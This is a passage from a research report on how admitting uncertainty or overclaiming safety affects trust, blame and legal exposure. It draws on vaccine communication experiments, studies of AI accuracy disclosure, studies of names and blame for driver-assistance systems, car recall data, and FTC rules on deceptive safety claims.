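After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen an interval were more willing to get the vaccine than people who had seen only "90%". They were also less surprised, with about 30% saying the vaccine was as effective as they had expected, compared with 11% of those who had seen the single figure. Most people who had seen the interval were still a little disappointed, which is reasonable, since the result was at the bottom of the interval. The interval also did little to preserve people's ratings of how effective the vaccine was.

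The safety version is closer to what an AI developer has to communicate, because residual risks are usually small rates of harm. In that version, the later benefit was weaker and the difference in willingness fell just short of statistical significance, perhaps because many people hardly noticed the bad news. The reported risk had tripled, but 36% of those who had seen only "2 in 10,000" said the update was about what they expected. The researchers suggest that 6 in 10,000 may have seemed about as small as 2 in 10,000. A regulator would be less likely to overlook the change.

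### When the outcome falls outside the range

Stedtnitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of giving a range to reduced surprise. People react most strongly to unexpected news, and a range makes the bad outcome one of the expected ones. On this account, a range should help much less if the outcome falls outside it.

In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the outcome fell outside the official's range of 50% to 70%. The figure turned out to be nearer 40%, yet the range still preserved more trust than the confident estimate. This may be because 40% is 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 below the bottom of the range. Another possible reason is that the official had said the data were limited, which prepared people for revisions of any size. If the distance matters, even a range that turns out to be wrong gives some protection. But if the statement about limited data preserved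 the trust, a company that publishes a narrow range without such a statement might do no better than one that publishes a single number. To find out, researchers would have to keep the announcement fixed and vary only how bad the news is, which neither team did.

This matters for AI because intervals like the note-writing company's account only for chance, and a software update or a move to hospital wards could put the true rate well outside them. It would be sensible for the company to say so when it publishes the interval, because that makes the statement more accurate, whether or not it also protects trust.

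Batteux and colleagues also cite three earlier studies from other fields, with mixed results. In one, people learned of a terrorist attack and then saw what intelligence forecasters had predicted. They judged the forecasters who had expressed uncertainty to be more credible and less to blame. In a study of investment forecasts that proved wrong, people had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but did not pull out of the investment. In the third, on geological forecasts, the researchers found no difference between certain and uncertain forecasts in how much credibility the forecaster lost after an unlikely event.

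### What admitting uncertainty costs at the start

Much larger experiments have tested the first stage alone. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that compared numerical and verbal ways of expressing uncertainty. In one text, an official report put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

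Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the estimate that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, used current and predicted daily deaths. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with seeing the number alone.

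| Experiments | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: words | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | about −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | +0.07 | −0.25 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

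Giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number in the two larger datasets and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about uncertainty reduced trust more. Readers should rely a little less on an estimate they learn is imprecise, so trust in the source is the better test of whether disclosing uncertainty backfires.

The finding about ranges also held outside the laboratory. Van der Bles and colleagues showed readers of the BBC News website different versions of a real article. One version gave the unemployment rate as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, the range did not measurably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

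People can learn from a range that a number is uncertain, but without further context they may not learn how uncertain it is. When the researchers doubled or halved the width of the range, participants did not see the number as any more or less uncertain. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain the number seemed.

The vague sentence in these experiments resembles the notice that "AI can make mistakes". If the results carry over, a company that replaces its error rate with such a notice gives its users less information, and they trust it less. But a company should not expect stating a range to increase trust immediately. Kerr and colleagues found no case in which stating uncertainty increased trust in the number or its source.

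Speakers may also want things other than trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive texts based on official material with balanced versions that gave benefits, risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. For Covid vaccines, people trusted the two versions about equally. For a new nuclear power plant, 1,034 people each read one version, and those who read the balanced one trusted both the information (d = 0.17) and its producers (d = 0.20) slightly more. On both topics, the balanced version did best among people who were already sceptical. But the persuasive text won more support for the power plant, even though people trusted it less. A company that judges its messages by sales could therefore choose the persuasive text.

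### Unwarranted doubt and unwelcome facts

Stating uncertainty can do harm when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported the scientific consensus that there is no link between vaccines and autism. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the new text said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar across political affiliations.

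The revised wording clearly underclaims. No study can show that a risk is zero, so a health agency could say the same of almost any product, but readers will reasonably assume that the agency had a particular reason to mention this one.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the new text also said that "studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities". That accusation could reduce trust in a health agency on its own. The researchers also do not regard their results as an argument against openness. They say in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that authorities should communicate uncertainty in proportion to the evidence.

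Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues ran experiments on candour about vaccines with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They found that openness about a vaccine's negative features increased trust but reduced acceptance of the vaccine. But according to Stedtnitz and colleagues' summary of the results, stating that a vaccine was less safe or effective than a flu vaccine reduced willingness to be vaccinated barely more than vague reassurances did, such as calling its side effects "acceptable".

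*Navigating doubt* (2026) reports a one-stage experiment on a new medical treatment. People who read that the treatment's effects were uncertain thought it less effective and were less inclined to accept it. Neither result shows that candour failed, because some people should decide against a product with a serious drawback once they know about it. During a pandemic, a health agency may regard each refusal as a loss to public health, but a company selling note-writing software can't use that reason to justify withholding the error rate from a doctor who would have declined the software had they known it.

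### Stated and observed accuracy in AI

Lai and Tan (2019) studied part of this problem with AI in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone do little better than chance. Their software was right 87% of the time. Compared with people who worked unaided, those who saw its predictions were about 21% more accurate, and those who also saw its true accuracy figure were about 46% more accurate. People who didn't know how accurate the software was ignored too much of its advice, so a developer that leaves out a high accuracy figure can make its users worse off.

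Lai and Tan then gave other groups the same predictions with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. The task had only two possible answers, so 50% accuracy would be no better than a coin toss. Yet people who saw the 50% figure trusted the predictions more than people who saw no accuracy figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the effect disappeared.

Perhaps any percentage makes a system sound as though somebody has tested it. If so, an accurate number can reassure people whatever its value, and a developer needs to check how its audience interprets the number as well as whether it is correct. One experiment with online workers, hotel reviews and a simple classifier is limited evidence for this, but it is a reason not to assume that publishing a figure will make users' expectations match it.

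People might correct their expectations after using a system for a while. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with chatbots. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, some always for the wrong one, and some were right half the time.

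When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

An overclaim reduces users' trust in a developer only after they find out it was wrong. A crash is obvious to a Tesla driver, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never learn that the answer was wrong, and could go on believing the developer's claims for years. In such cases, the bad news has to come from someone else, such as a researcher, a journalist or a court.

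None of this tests what happens when an AI system fails after its developer has made a confident or cautious claim about it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the number of errors people see and the difficulty of the tasks, but not what anyone claimed beforehand. The researchers predicted that errors on easy tasks would discourage people more because they are more surprising. The vaccine experiments use the same reasoning, but here the expectation comes from the task rather than the developer.

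Experiments that vary an AI developer's claim before a failure seem to be rare. Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on algorithms with higher stated or observed accuracy, but those algorithms gave advice in fixed formats. They know of no study in the newer literature on persuasion by language models that has systematically varied stated or observed accuracy. Experiments on product names come closer to testing the effect of a developer's claim.

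### From vaccine announcements to AI companies

The vaccine results probably carry over to AI companies in direction, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

One difference is who is speaking. Batteux and colleagues used a government official, and their participants began with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They suggest that people may read uncertainty as honesty in a politician but as incompetence in a doctor. It is unclear how people would read it in a software company. Some might see a list of limitations as honest, and others might assume it was written for legal protection. The best evidence on this comes from Stedtnitz and colleagues, whose speaker was a manufacturer with a vaccine to sell. Giving an interval did almost no harm to people's views of the vaccine at the start and helped somewhat later,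 but the study did not measure trust in the manufacturer.

Competition could make candour riskier for companies than these experiments suggest. Each participant saw one announcement about one vaccine, so the experiments did not test how people choose between competing claims. A hospital choosing note-writing software might compare one company's figure of 20 harmful errors per 100,000 notes with a rival's promise of "clinical-grade safety". The candid company could lose the sale before any bad news emerged about its rival's product. That risk gives companies an understandable reason to hesitate, but it is also a reason for buyers or regulators to demand the same figures from everyone.

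Another difference is that participants in both vaccine experiments got the bad news within the same survey, while the first announcement was still fresh. Over months, many people would forget what a company had said, and the advantage of the cautious version might fade. But journalists and lawyers tend to look up old claims after a failure.

Communication during the pandemic provides some evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines, 265 of whom said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265, about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms, and about 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. This evidence is weak because the survey had no comparison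 group and people do not always know why they hold their opinions. Still, the complaints about incomprehensible communication suggest that a company would gain little by adding caveats nobody can understand.

Whether a company's claims turn out to be right also seems to affect trust more than how it words them. In a pretest for *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, researchers showed people real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic. One group saw statements that had mostly proved correct, and the other saw statements by the same scientists that had mostly proved wrong. Trust in science differed between the groups by d = 0.74, about twice the gap that Batteux and colleagues found between their confident and uncertain announcements. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of trust. The researchers found no evidence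 that trust changed people's health intentions, so a company could lose a good deal of trust without losing many customers, at least for a while.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the bad news in the vaccine experiments was a revised percentage, whereas with AI it is often a single event, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian or a medical note listing the wrong dose. One harmful note doesn't contradict a company that said to expect 20 in every 100,000, but it seems to contradict a company that said its software was safe. The closest evidence is divided on whether the public would treat the first company more leniently. Expressing uncertainty protected the intelligence forecasters but had no detectable benefit for the geological ones.

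## Experiments and market data on names, reputation and blame

A safety claim can change how people use a product and, after an accident, whom they blame and whether they keep buying it. Researchers have studied each of these effects, mostly with cars, but they have rarely studied all of them for the same claim.

### One driving system under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested the early steps on a real freeway. The study was for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity that American motoring clubs set up. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never used partial automation. Everyone drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. Its Super Cruise system steers and controls speed on mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep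 watching the road.

Half the participants learned about the system as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed its abilities and how much work it saved. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third had a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist materials described "hands-free" driving, while the AutonoDrive materials described "self-driving", and the driver in the AutonoDrive video smiled with her hands behind her head. Both versions included instructions to pay attention and be ready to take over.

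After the training, 88 of the 90 people correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. But when asked whether the car would avoid a collision by itself if a car in the next lane started moving into theirs, 42% of the AutonoDrive group (about 19 people) said it probably or definitely would, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group (about 2 people). The system responded only to vehicles ahead, and both sets of materials said so.

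The AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in all eight collision scenarios on the questionnaire. Its members were also more willing to do other things while driving with the system on. Compared with driving an ordinary car, 65% were more willing to eat, against 27% of the DriveAssist group, and 45% were more willing to talk on a handheld phone, against 13%.

A company could therefore test its warnings, find that 98% of customers understood them, and still have given many of them a false picture of the risk. Both groups had what the medical-device guidance calls "information for safety", but they judged the residual risk differently.

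Singer and Jenness maintain that neither version contained false information. That seems generous. The AutonoDrive materials called the system "autonomous driving technology", but the engineering definitions in Singer and Jenness's own report reserve "self-driving" for systems that need no constant supervision. It would be fairer to say they compared a calibrated description with an overclaim that came with accurate warnings.

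The groups also differed on the road. During a 31-mile drive, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and the DriveAssist group 77%. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so the gap shows greater confidence but not necessarily misuse. A better test of danger came when the system reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without warning. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. However, the main comparison used a four-second limit and found no reliable difference. The researcher in the passenger seat also often told slow drivers to take over, which makes the result harder to interpret.

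Körber, Baseler and Bengler got a clearer result in a German driving simulator in 2018, according to Singer and Jenness' review of earlier work. Their participants used a more advanced system, which asks the driver to take over when necessary. Those who read an introduction designed to raise trust in it looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash than those who read one designed to lower trust.

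### Experience does not always correct a false belief

After the drive in the Cadillac, people in both groups trusted the system more, including in situations it could not handle. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group and 56% of the AutonoDrive group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed. Afterwards, 62% and 67% thought so, which made the DriveAssist group almost as likely to be wrong as the AutonoDrive group.

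The drivers' experience helps explain this. Half an hour on a quiet, dry highway gave the system few chances to fail, so they generalized from a pleasant trip. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, users likewise kept trusting unreliable chatbots if nobody told them the right answers.

People who encounter a system's limits can correct their beliefs about it. In a 2013 study that Singer and Jenness summarize, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One description was accurate, one left out potential problems, and one added problems that did not exist. Over three drives in a simulator, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate. Trust rose in the groups that read the accurate description or the one with nonexistent problems. It fell in the group whose description left out potential problems,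 and that group ended up trusting the system least.

This is the driving experiment most like the vaccine studies, in which trust fell further after bad news when the earlier announcements had been confident. It also gives some reason to prefer an accurate description to a gloomy one, because people given the accurate description trusted the system more from the start and didn't lose that trust later.

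### Five names and no other information

The name AutonoDrive came with its own booklet, tone of voice and photographs, so Singer and Jenness can't say how much of the effect was due to the name. A telephone survey for the IIHS tested names alone. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) asked 2,005 American drivers which activities would be safe while a system was on, giving each driver two names picked at random from Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Respondents weren't told the brands or given any description of the systems, according to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019).

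Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019) reports on a survey in which people were more likely to call each activity safe under the name "Autopilot" than under any of four other names. Almost half thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, although Tesla's manual described the steering function as "hands-on". Responses to the other four names differed less from one another. People were less likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise, one of those four, even though it allowed hands-free driving.

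The survey has its own weakness, which is that "Autopilot" was already famous by 2018. Some respondents must have recognized it as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about the car, including its fatal crashes and its chief executive's promises. An invented name like AutonoDrive has no such history. Taken together, the two studies make a good case that names matter, though neither shows how many crashes a name causes. (The California ruling on Tesla's marketing dealt with "Autopilot" too.)

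### Blame when a person and a machine share control

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presented respondents with descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while one driver was in charge and a second was supposed to step in if necessary. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Respondents rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the ratings of the car with those of its manufacturer.

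When only one driver made a mistake, for example by swerving a car that was on a safe course, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When the driver in charge headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, both had made a mistake, but people in the first study rated the human about 17 points higher for blame than the machine. The machine's ratings averaged 57 when it was in charge and 53 when it was the backup. A person's presence seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. In the second study, a fully autonomous car that made the fatal mistake alone scored 76, and a machine that made it under human supervision scored 60.

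The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes three studies, published in 2020, with 5,000 respondents in total. In the third, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared. So the result may not hold for every kind of shared mistake.

This still matters for overclaiming, because an inflated product name makes this kind of crash more likely. Suppose a driver who thinks the car will drive itself safely checks her phone, and the software misses a truck. Both have made a mistake, but if people react as Awad's respondents did, they will blame her more than the company whose product name encouraged her to look away. The company's earlier claims can count against it only if somebody brings them up.

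Peng Liu and Yong Du found the opposite pattern. In their study, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver for crashes of partly automated cars. But each crash had a single cause, and the study described the machine's and the driver's failures differently. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) points out that the machine had a "malfunction" while the human was guilty of "inattentiveness". A malfunction suggests a defective product, whereas everyone's attention lapses now and then. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to.

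### Blame when the machine drives alone

People tend to blame the machine more when there is no human driver to share the blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian, and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, gave 2,647 people accounts of accidents. When the accounts left out the details, people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers. They also blamed the car company heavily, but not when a human had been driving. The first news of a real crash usually lacks details too, so people presumably fill the gaps with what they already believe about the technology.

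Those beliefs can also reduce the blame a machine receives. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, at Cardiff University, showed 206 people the same six road incidents with either a human or an autonomous system driving. In five of them, people blamed the autonomous system more and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they judged the human much more harshly. A second experiment found that this was because people thought a human driver should have seen the incident coming and expected less of a machine. People seem to blame each kind of driver most when it fails at something they think it does well.

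If so, advertising could change how much forgiveness a company gets. A company that boasted that its car anticipated danger better than any person would give up the excuse that helped the machine in the bus incident. But the Cardiff researchers did not test this. Everyone who judged the autonomous system read the same claim, that it had "an impeccable safety record". That phrase may have raised expectations and added to the blame, though the human driver was also described favorably, as "experienced".

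In three experiments published in 2026 in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, the same team (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues) asked people to judge drivers who used their discretion, for instance by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through. People blamed autonomous vehicles more than humans for the same illegal manoeuvres. For legal manoeuvres, the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was. The researchers suspect that when a manoeuvre is legal, people think less about whether it was justified and more about how well the driver carried it out.

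People can blame automated systems for crashes the systems did not cause. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews a simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car was clearly at fault. People who had been driving themselves blamed the other car, while people who had been using the automated system put some of the blame on the system. In a study by Liu, Du and Xu, people found a crash less acceptable if it involved a self-driving car, even when a third party was responsible. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025), an article for managers by a Harvard marketing professor, lists people's tendency to blame the AI first as one of the attitudes companies should prepare for. Because people may blame a system that hasn't failed, describing it honestly won't necessarily protect its developer from blame.

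### Judges

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges would be more even-handed, using a sample of 967, nearly all trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. In their scenario, a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building fooled either a human driver's eyes or a driverless car's sensors. The same company owned the taxi in both versions.

In the first study, the pedestrian had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone, and 518 judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. On average, they assigned the taxi 52% of the fault if it was driverless and 43% if a person was driving. The gap is larger in practice, because a pedestrian who is more than half at fault gets nothing under the rules in these states. 67% of the judges would have let her recover something if the taxi was driverless, compared with 51% if a person was driving.

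That result is defensible, because a judge might reasonably expect a sensor to cope with glare better than a human eye and hold the company to the higher standard. The result of the second study is harder to defend. The company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for the victim's pain and suffering. For the same injuries, they awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi was driverless and $256,000 if a person was driving.

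The median award was $100,000 in both versions, but the averages differed because of awards at the extremes. Twenty-one judges awarded nothing against the human-driven taxi, compared with nine against the driverless one, and somewhat more judges awarded a million dollars or more against the driverless taxi. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information. The effect was much stronger among Republican judges, whose average award rose from $172,000 to $365,000, than among Democratic judges, whose average rose from $409,000 to $430,000.

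The judges in the driverless version had read that "extensive research and experience" showed similar accident rates for self-driving and human-driven cars. This fair comparison did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but there was no version without the statement to test this.

In Minnesota and Texas, judges assigned 39% of the fault to a human driver named "Brad", 47% to one named "Bonnie", and 52% to a driverless car. The figures for Bonnie and the car were not reliably different. Any bias judges have against driverless cars is not obviously stronger than the bias some of them have against women drivers.

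### Which experiments varied a claim

Three things explain most of the disagreement between these results: whether a human could share the blame, whether one or both drivers had made a mistake, and what people thought each driver should be able to do. A company's claims could influence what people think a driver should be able to do, but the blame experiments mostly varied the driver and not the claims.

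| Study | What differed between groups or scenarios | Did a company's claim differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and Jenness | Name and emphasis of the training | Yes, but nobody judged a crash |
| Teoh | Name | Yes, but nobody judged a crash |
| Awad and colleagues | Who was driving and who made a mistake | No |
| Liu and Du | Whether the human or the automation caused the crash | No |
| Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues | Human or machine driver, and severity | No, the machine's record was always "impeccable" |
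| Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues | Human or machine driver, and type of manoeuvre | No |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | Human or machine driver | No, the machine's accident rate was always similar to a human's |

So most of these results can't show that an overclaim makes people angrier after a crash. They show that expectations influence blame, and the naming studies show that claims influence expectations. Overclaiming could plausibly increase blame by raising expectations, but that is an inference. De Freitas directly reports that people put more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do, and that they judge an AI more harshly if its maker has given it human qualities. According to the title of the paper by Waytz and his colleagues, human qualities make people trust an autonomous vehicle more. A friendly name and voice may therefore, like an overclaim, gain trust early and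 lose more of it after a failure.

### Car recalls from 1975 to 1999

Companies' claims are not randomly assigned outside the laboratory, but product recalls show how the market responds when companies admit to defects. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) examined 25 years of car recalls in the United States and found that manufacturers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty. This matches the prediction that buyers expect more of a respected manufacturer and are therefore more surprised by a defect. The study also tested the opposite prediction, that a good reputation would reduce the penalty because reputations change slowly.

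A respected company may lose a larger share of its sales after a recall and still sell more than a less admired rival. Suppose it sells 100,000 cars a year and loses 10,000 sales, while the rival sells 60,000 and loses 3,000. The respected company has lost 10% of its sales and the rival 5%, but the respected company still sells 33,000 more cars. The result therefore doesn't show that a company is better off promising little.

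Reputation is also different from advertising. In a later study of American recalls over the same years, *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, Rhee (2009) measured a manufacturer's reputation by consumers' past ratings of its quality. A company with good ratings has mostly earned them. If the earlier result reflects surprise, even a calibrated claim to be very safe hurts the company when something fails, simply because people believed it. We can't tell from the recall data whether an unearned reputation does more harm, but it seems likely, because the company has no good record to point to afterwards.

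Because these are market data, factors other than a feeling of betrayal may have enlarged the penalty for respected brands. Journalists may cover their recalls more, and their customers may follow the news more closely or be better able to afford another car. Earlier studies that Rhee cites found that share prices and sales fell immediately after companies disclosed defects, but the long-term effects are unclear.

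Rhee and Haunschild also found that manufacturers lost less if they had few rivals of equal reputation, and if they specialized in one kind of car. The first finding is a reason for caution when interpreting the market's reaction to an AI failure. A hospital that has built its records around one company's note-writing software may keep paying for it after a serious error because switching is too hard, and the company could mistake that for forgiveness.

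A penalty might at least push companies to make safer products. Rhee found that car manufacturers with the best and the worst reputations did more to reduce their recalls than those in the middle. He argues that the worst had an obvious problem to solve and the best had the most to lose. That motive might weaken if a company comes to believe its own overclaim, but car recalls don't test this directly. They also provide little evidence about candour. In their review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) describe a voluntary recall as managers choosing to disclose bad news, and count it among the causes of recalls that researchers have neglected.

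### Polls and robotaxi crashes

It is hard to tell from opinion polls whether a well-known robotaxi crash changes what the public thinks. The ideal poll would ask similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after the crash. Such polls are hard to find because nobody knows when to run the first one, and general surveys can't isolate the effect of a single event.

In a survey by AAA, the federation of American motoring clubs, 66% of drivers said they were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles and another 25% were unsure, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Survey*. Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive engineering research, said that fear had grown over the past few years. In The Georgia Virtue's *AAA survey*, he connects the increase with "numerous and well-publicized incidents involving current vehicle technologies".

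He may be right, but the timing alone doesn't show it. "Current vehicle technologies" includes driver assistance in private cars, so a Tesla crash on Autopilot could have frightened people away from robotaxis that work quite differently. News coverage grew along with the number of vehicles, while companies' promises, regulators' investigations and general unease about AI also changed. Widespread distrust also predates most robotaxi services. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2020, of 41,932 people in 51 countries. Few of them can have ridden in an autonomous vehicle, but only 44% considered such vehicles somewhat or very safe.

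AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* also reports that most drivers surveyed believed automatic emergency braking would stop their car if another car or a person was behind it. In AAA's own tests, reverse braking prevented a collision in only one of 40 runs with another vehicle crossing behind. So the public is afraid of full automation but also overrates the simpler systems already in its cars. A company that responded to the fear with general reassurance about automated driving could lead drivers to overrate those systems even more.

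### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

De Freitas reports that people who learn of one AI system's failure lose trust in other AI systems. This makes sense if they think of AI as a single technology. The wider distrust is sometimes justified, since products built on the same model can share its flaws.

Car buyers seem to behave differently. Rhee and Haunschild found that after a recall, it mattered whether the company at fault had equally respected rivals, presumably because disappointed customers went to them. Rivals would matter little if a recall made buyers distrust cars in general. A failure can therefore send business to a competitor or frighten people away from the whole industry, and which effect is larger probably depends on how well the public can tell the products apart. That is easy with cars, after a century of brands, but harder with chatbots or medical software,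 where a buyer may not know which model is inside.

Waymo drove most of its miles after Cruise, another robotaxi company, had stopped driverless operation, so any loss of trust in robotaxis evidently didn't stop Waymo from growing. But Waymo was also adding cars and cities and had one fewer competitor, so we can't tell from its mileage how many people avoided robotaxis because of Cruise, or how much faster Waymo would have grown without any loss of trust.

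If one company's AI failure does also make people distrust other developers, some of the damage from its exaggerated safety claims falls on rivals, even those that published honest error rates. That gives careful developers a commercial reason to want rules on safety claims that bind their competitors too.

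## The legal tests for a misleading safety claim

Overclaiming safety may increase the blame a company gets after an accident, and it can break the law even before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC judges AI companies by the same tests it developed in earlier cases about other products, including mouthwash and encyclopedias.

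### How the FTC judges a claim

Suppose the imaginary note-writing company advertises "clinical-grade safety, no known harmful errors" after finding no errors in 1,000 notes. The FTC would first consider the advertisement's overall message, which its policy statement on deception calls the net impression (FTC, 1983), and ask whether it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The agency doesn't have to show that the advertisement fooled anyone. If reasonable people could understand it in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. It isn't liable for outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

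When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Doctors know that medical records contain mistakes, so few would read the slogan as a promise of perfection. But many would assume that somebody had checked enough notes to find harmful errors if they were at all common, and a batch of 1,000 notes is too small for that.

Accurate fine print often does not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that even a warning people understand may not be enough, so a carmaker could prove that its customers understood the warning and still lose the case.

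The FTC is more lenient about omissions. It treats an omission as deceptive if the missing fact was needed to keep a claim, a sale or a reasonable expectation from being misleading, but not merely because consumers would have benefited from knowing it. So some omissions that a careful developer would avoid are probably lawful.

The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect whether people buy a product or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, so a safety claim will nearly always meet this requirement.

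An advertiser must also have substantiation, which means holding evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) reasons that anyone who states a fact about a product implies a reasonable basis for it, so stating it without one is deceptive. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that this holds whether or not the claim is true. If the company had guessed the figure it published, 20 harmful errors per 100,000 notes, it would have broken the law even if a later review confirmed the figure. The FTC might well decide not to prosecute, since it can consider later evidence when choosing cases and drafting orders.

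The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If an ad doesn't say how much evidence supports it, the FTC weighs factors including the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. It sets no general sample size or confidence level. For a claim about harmful errors in medical notes, an expert would presumably expect a review of enough notes to find some.

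Puffery, the kind of exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, needs no evidence. "The note-taker your clinic will love" is puffery. "Clinical-grade safety" is harder to classify, but a doctor could reasonably take it to mean that the software meets some medical standard, which would make it a factual claim. Context also matters. The FTC rejected the puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase reinforced specific claims that the antenna outperformed others. A vague word like "safe" next to a list of test results could have the same effect.

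The FTC is more hesitant to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat customers. AI safety claims, by contrast, are usually very hard to judge, because users often can't tell when a system is wrong.

### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC sued the company in November 2024, alleging that it had claimed its AI would detect all weapons without flagging harmless belongings, screen people faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. More than 800 schools had the scanners.

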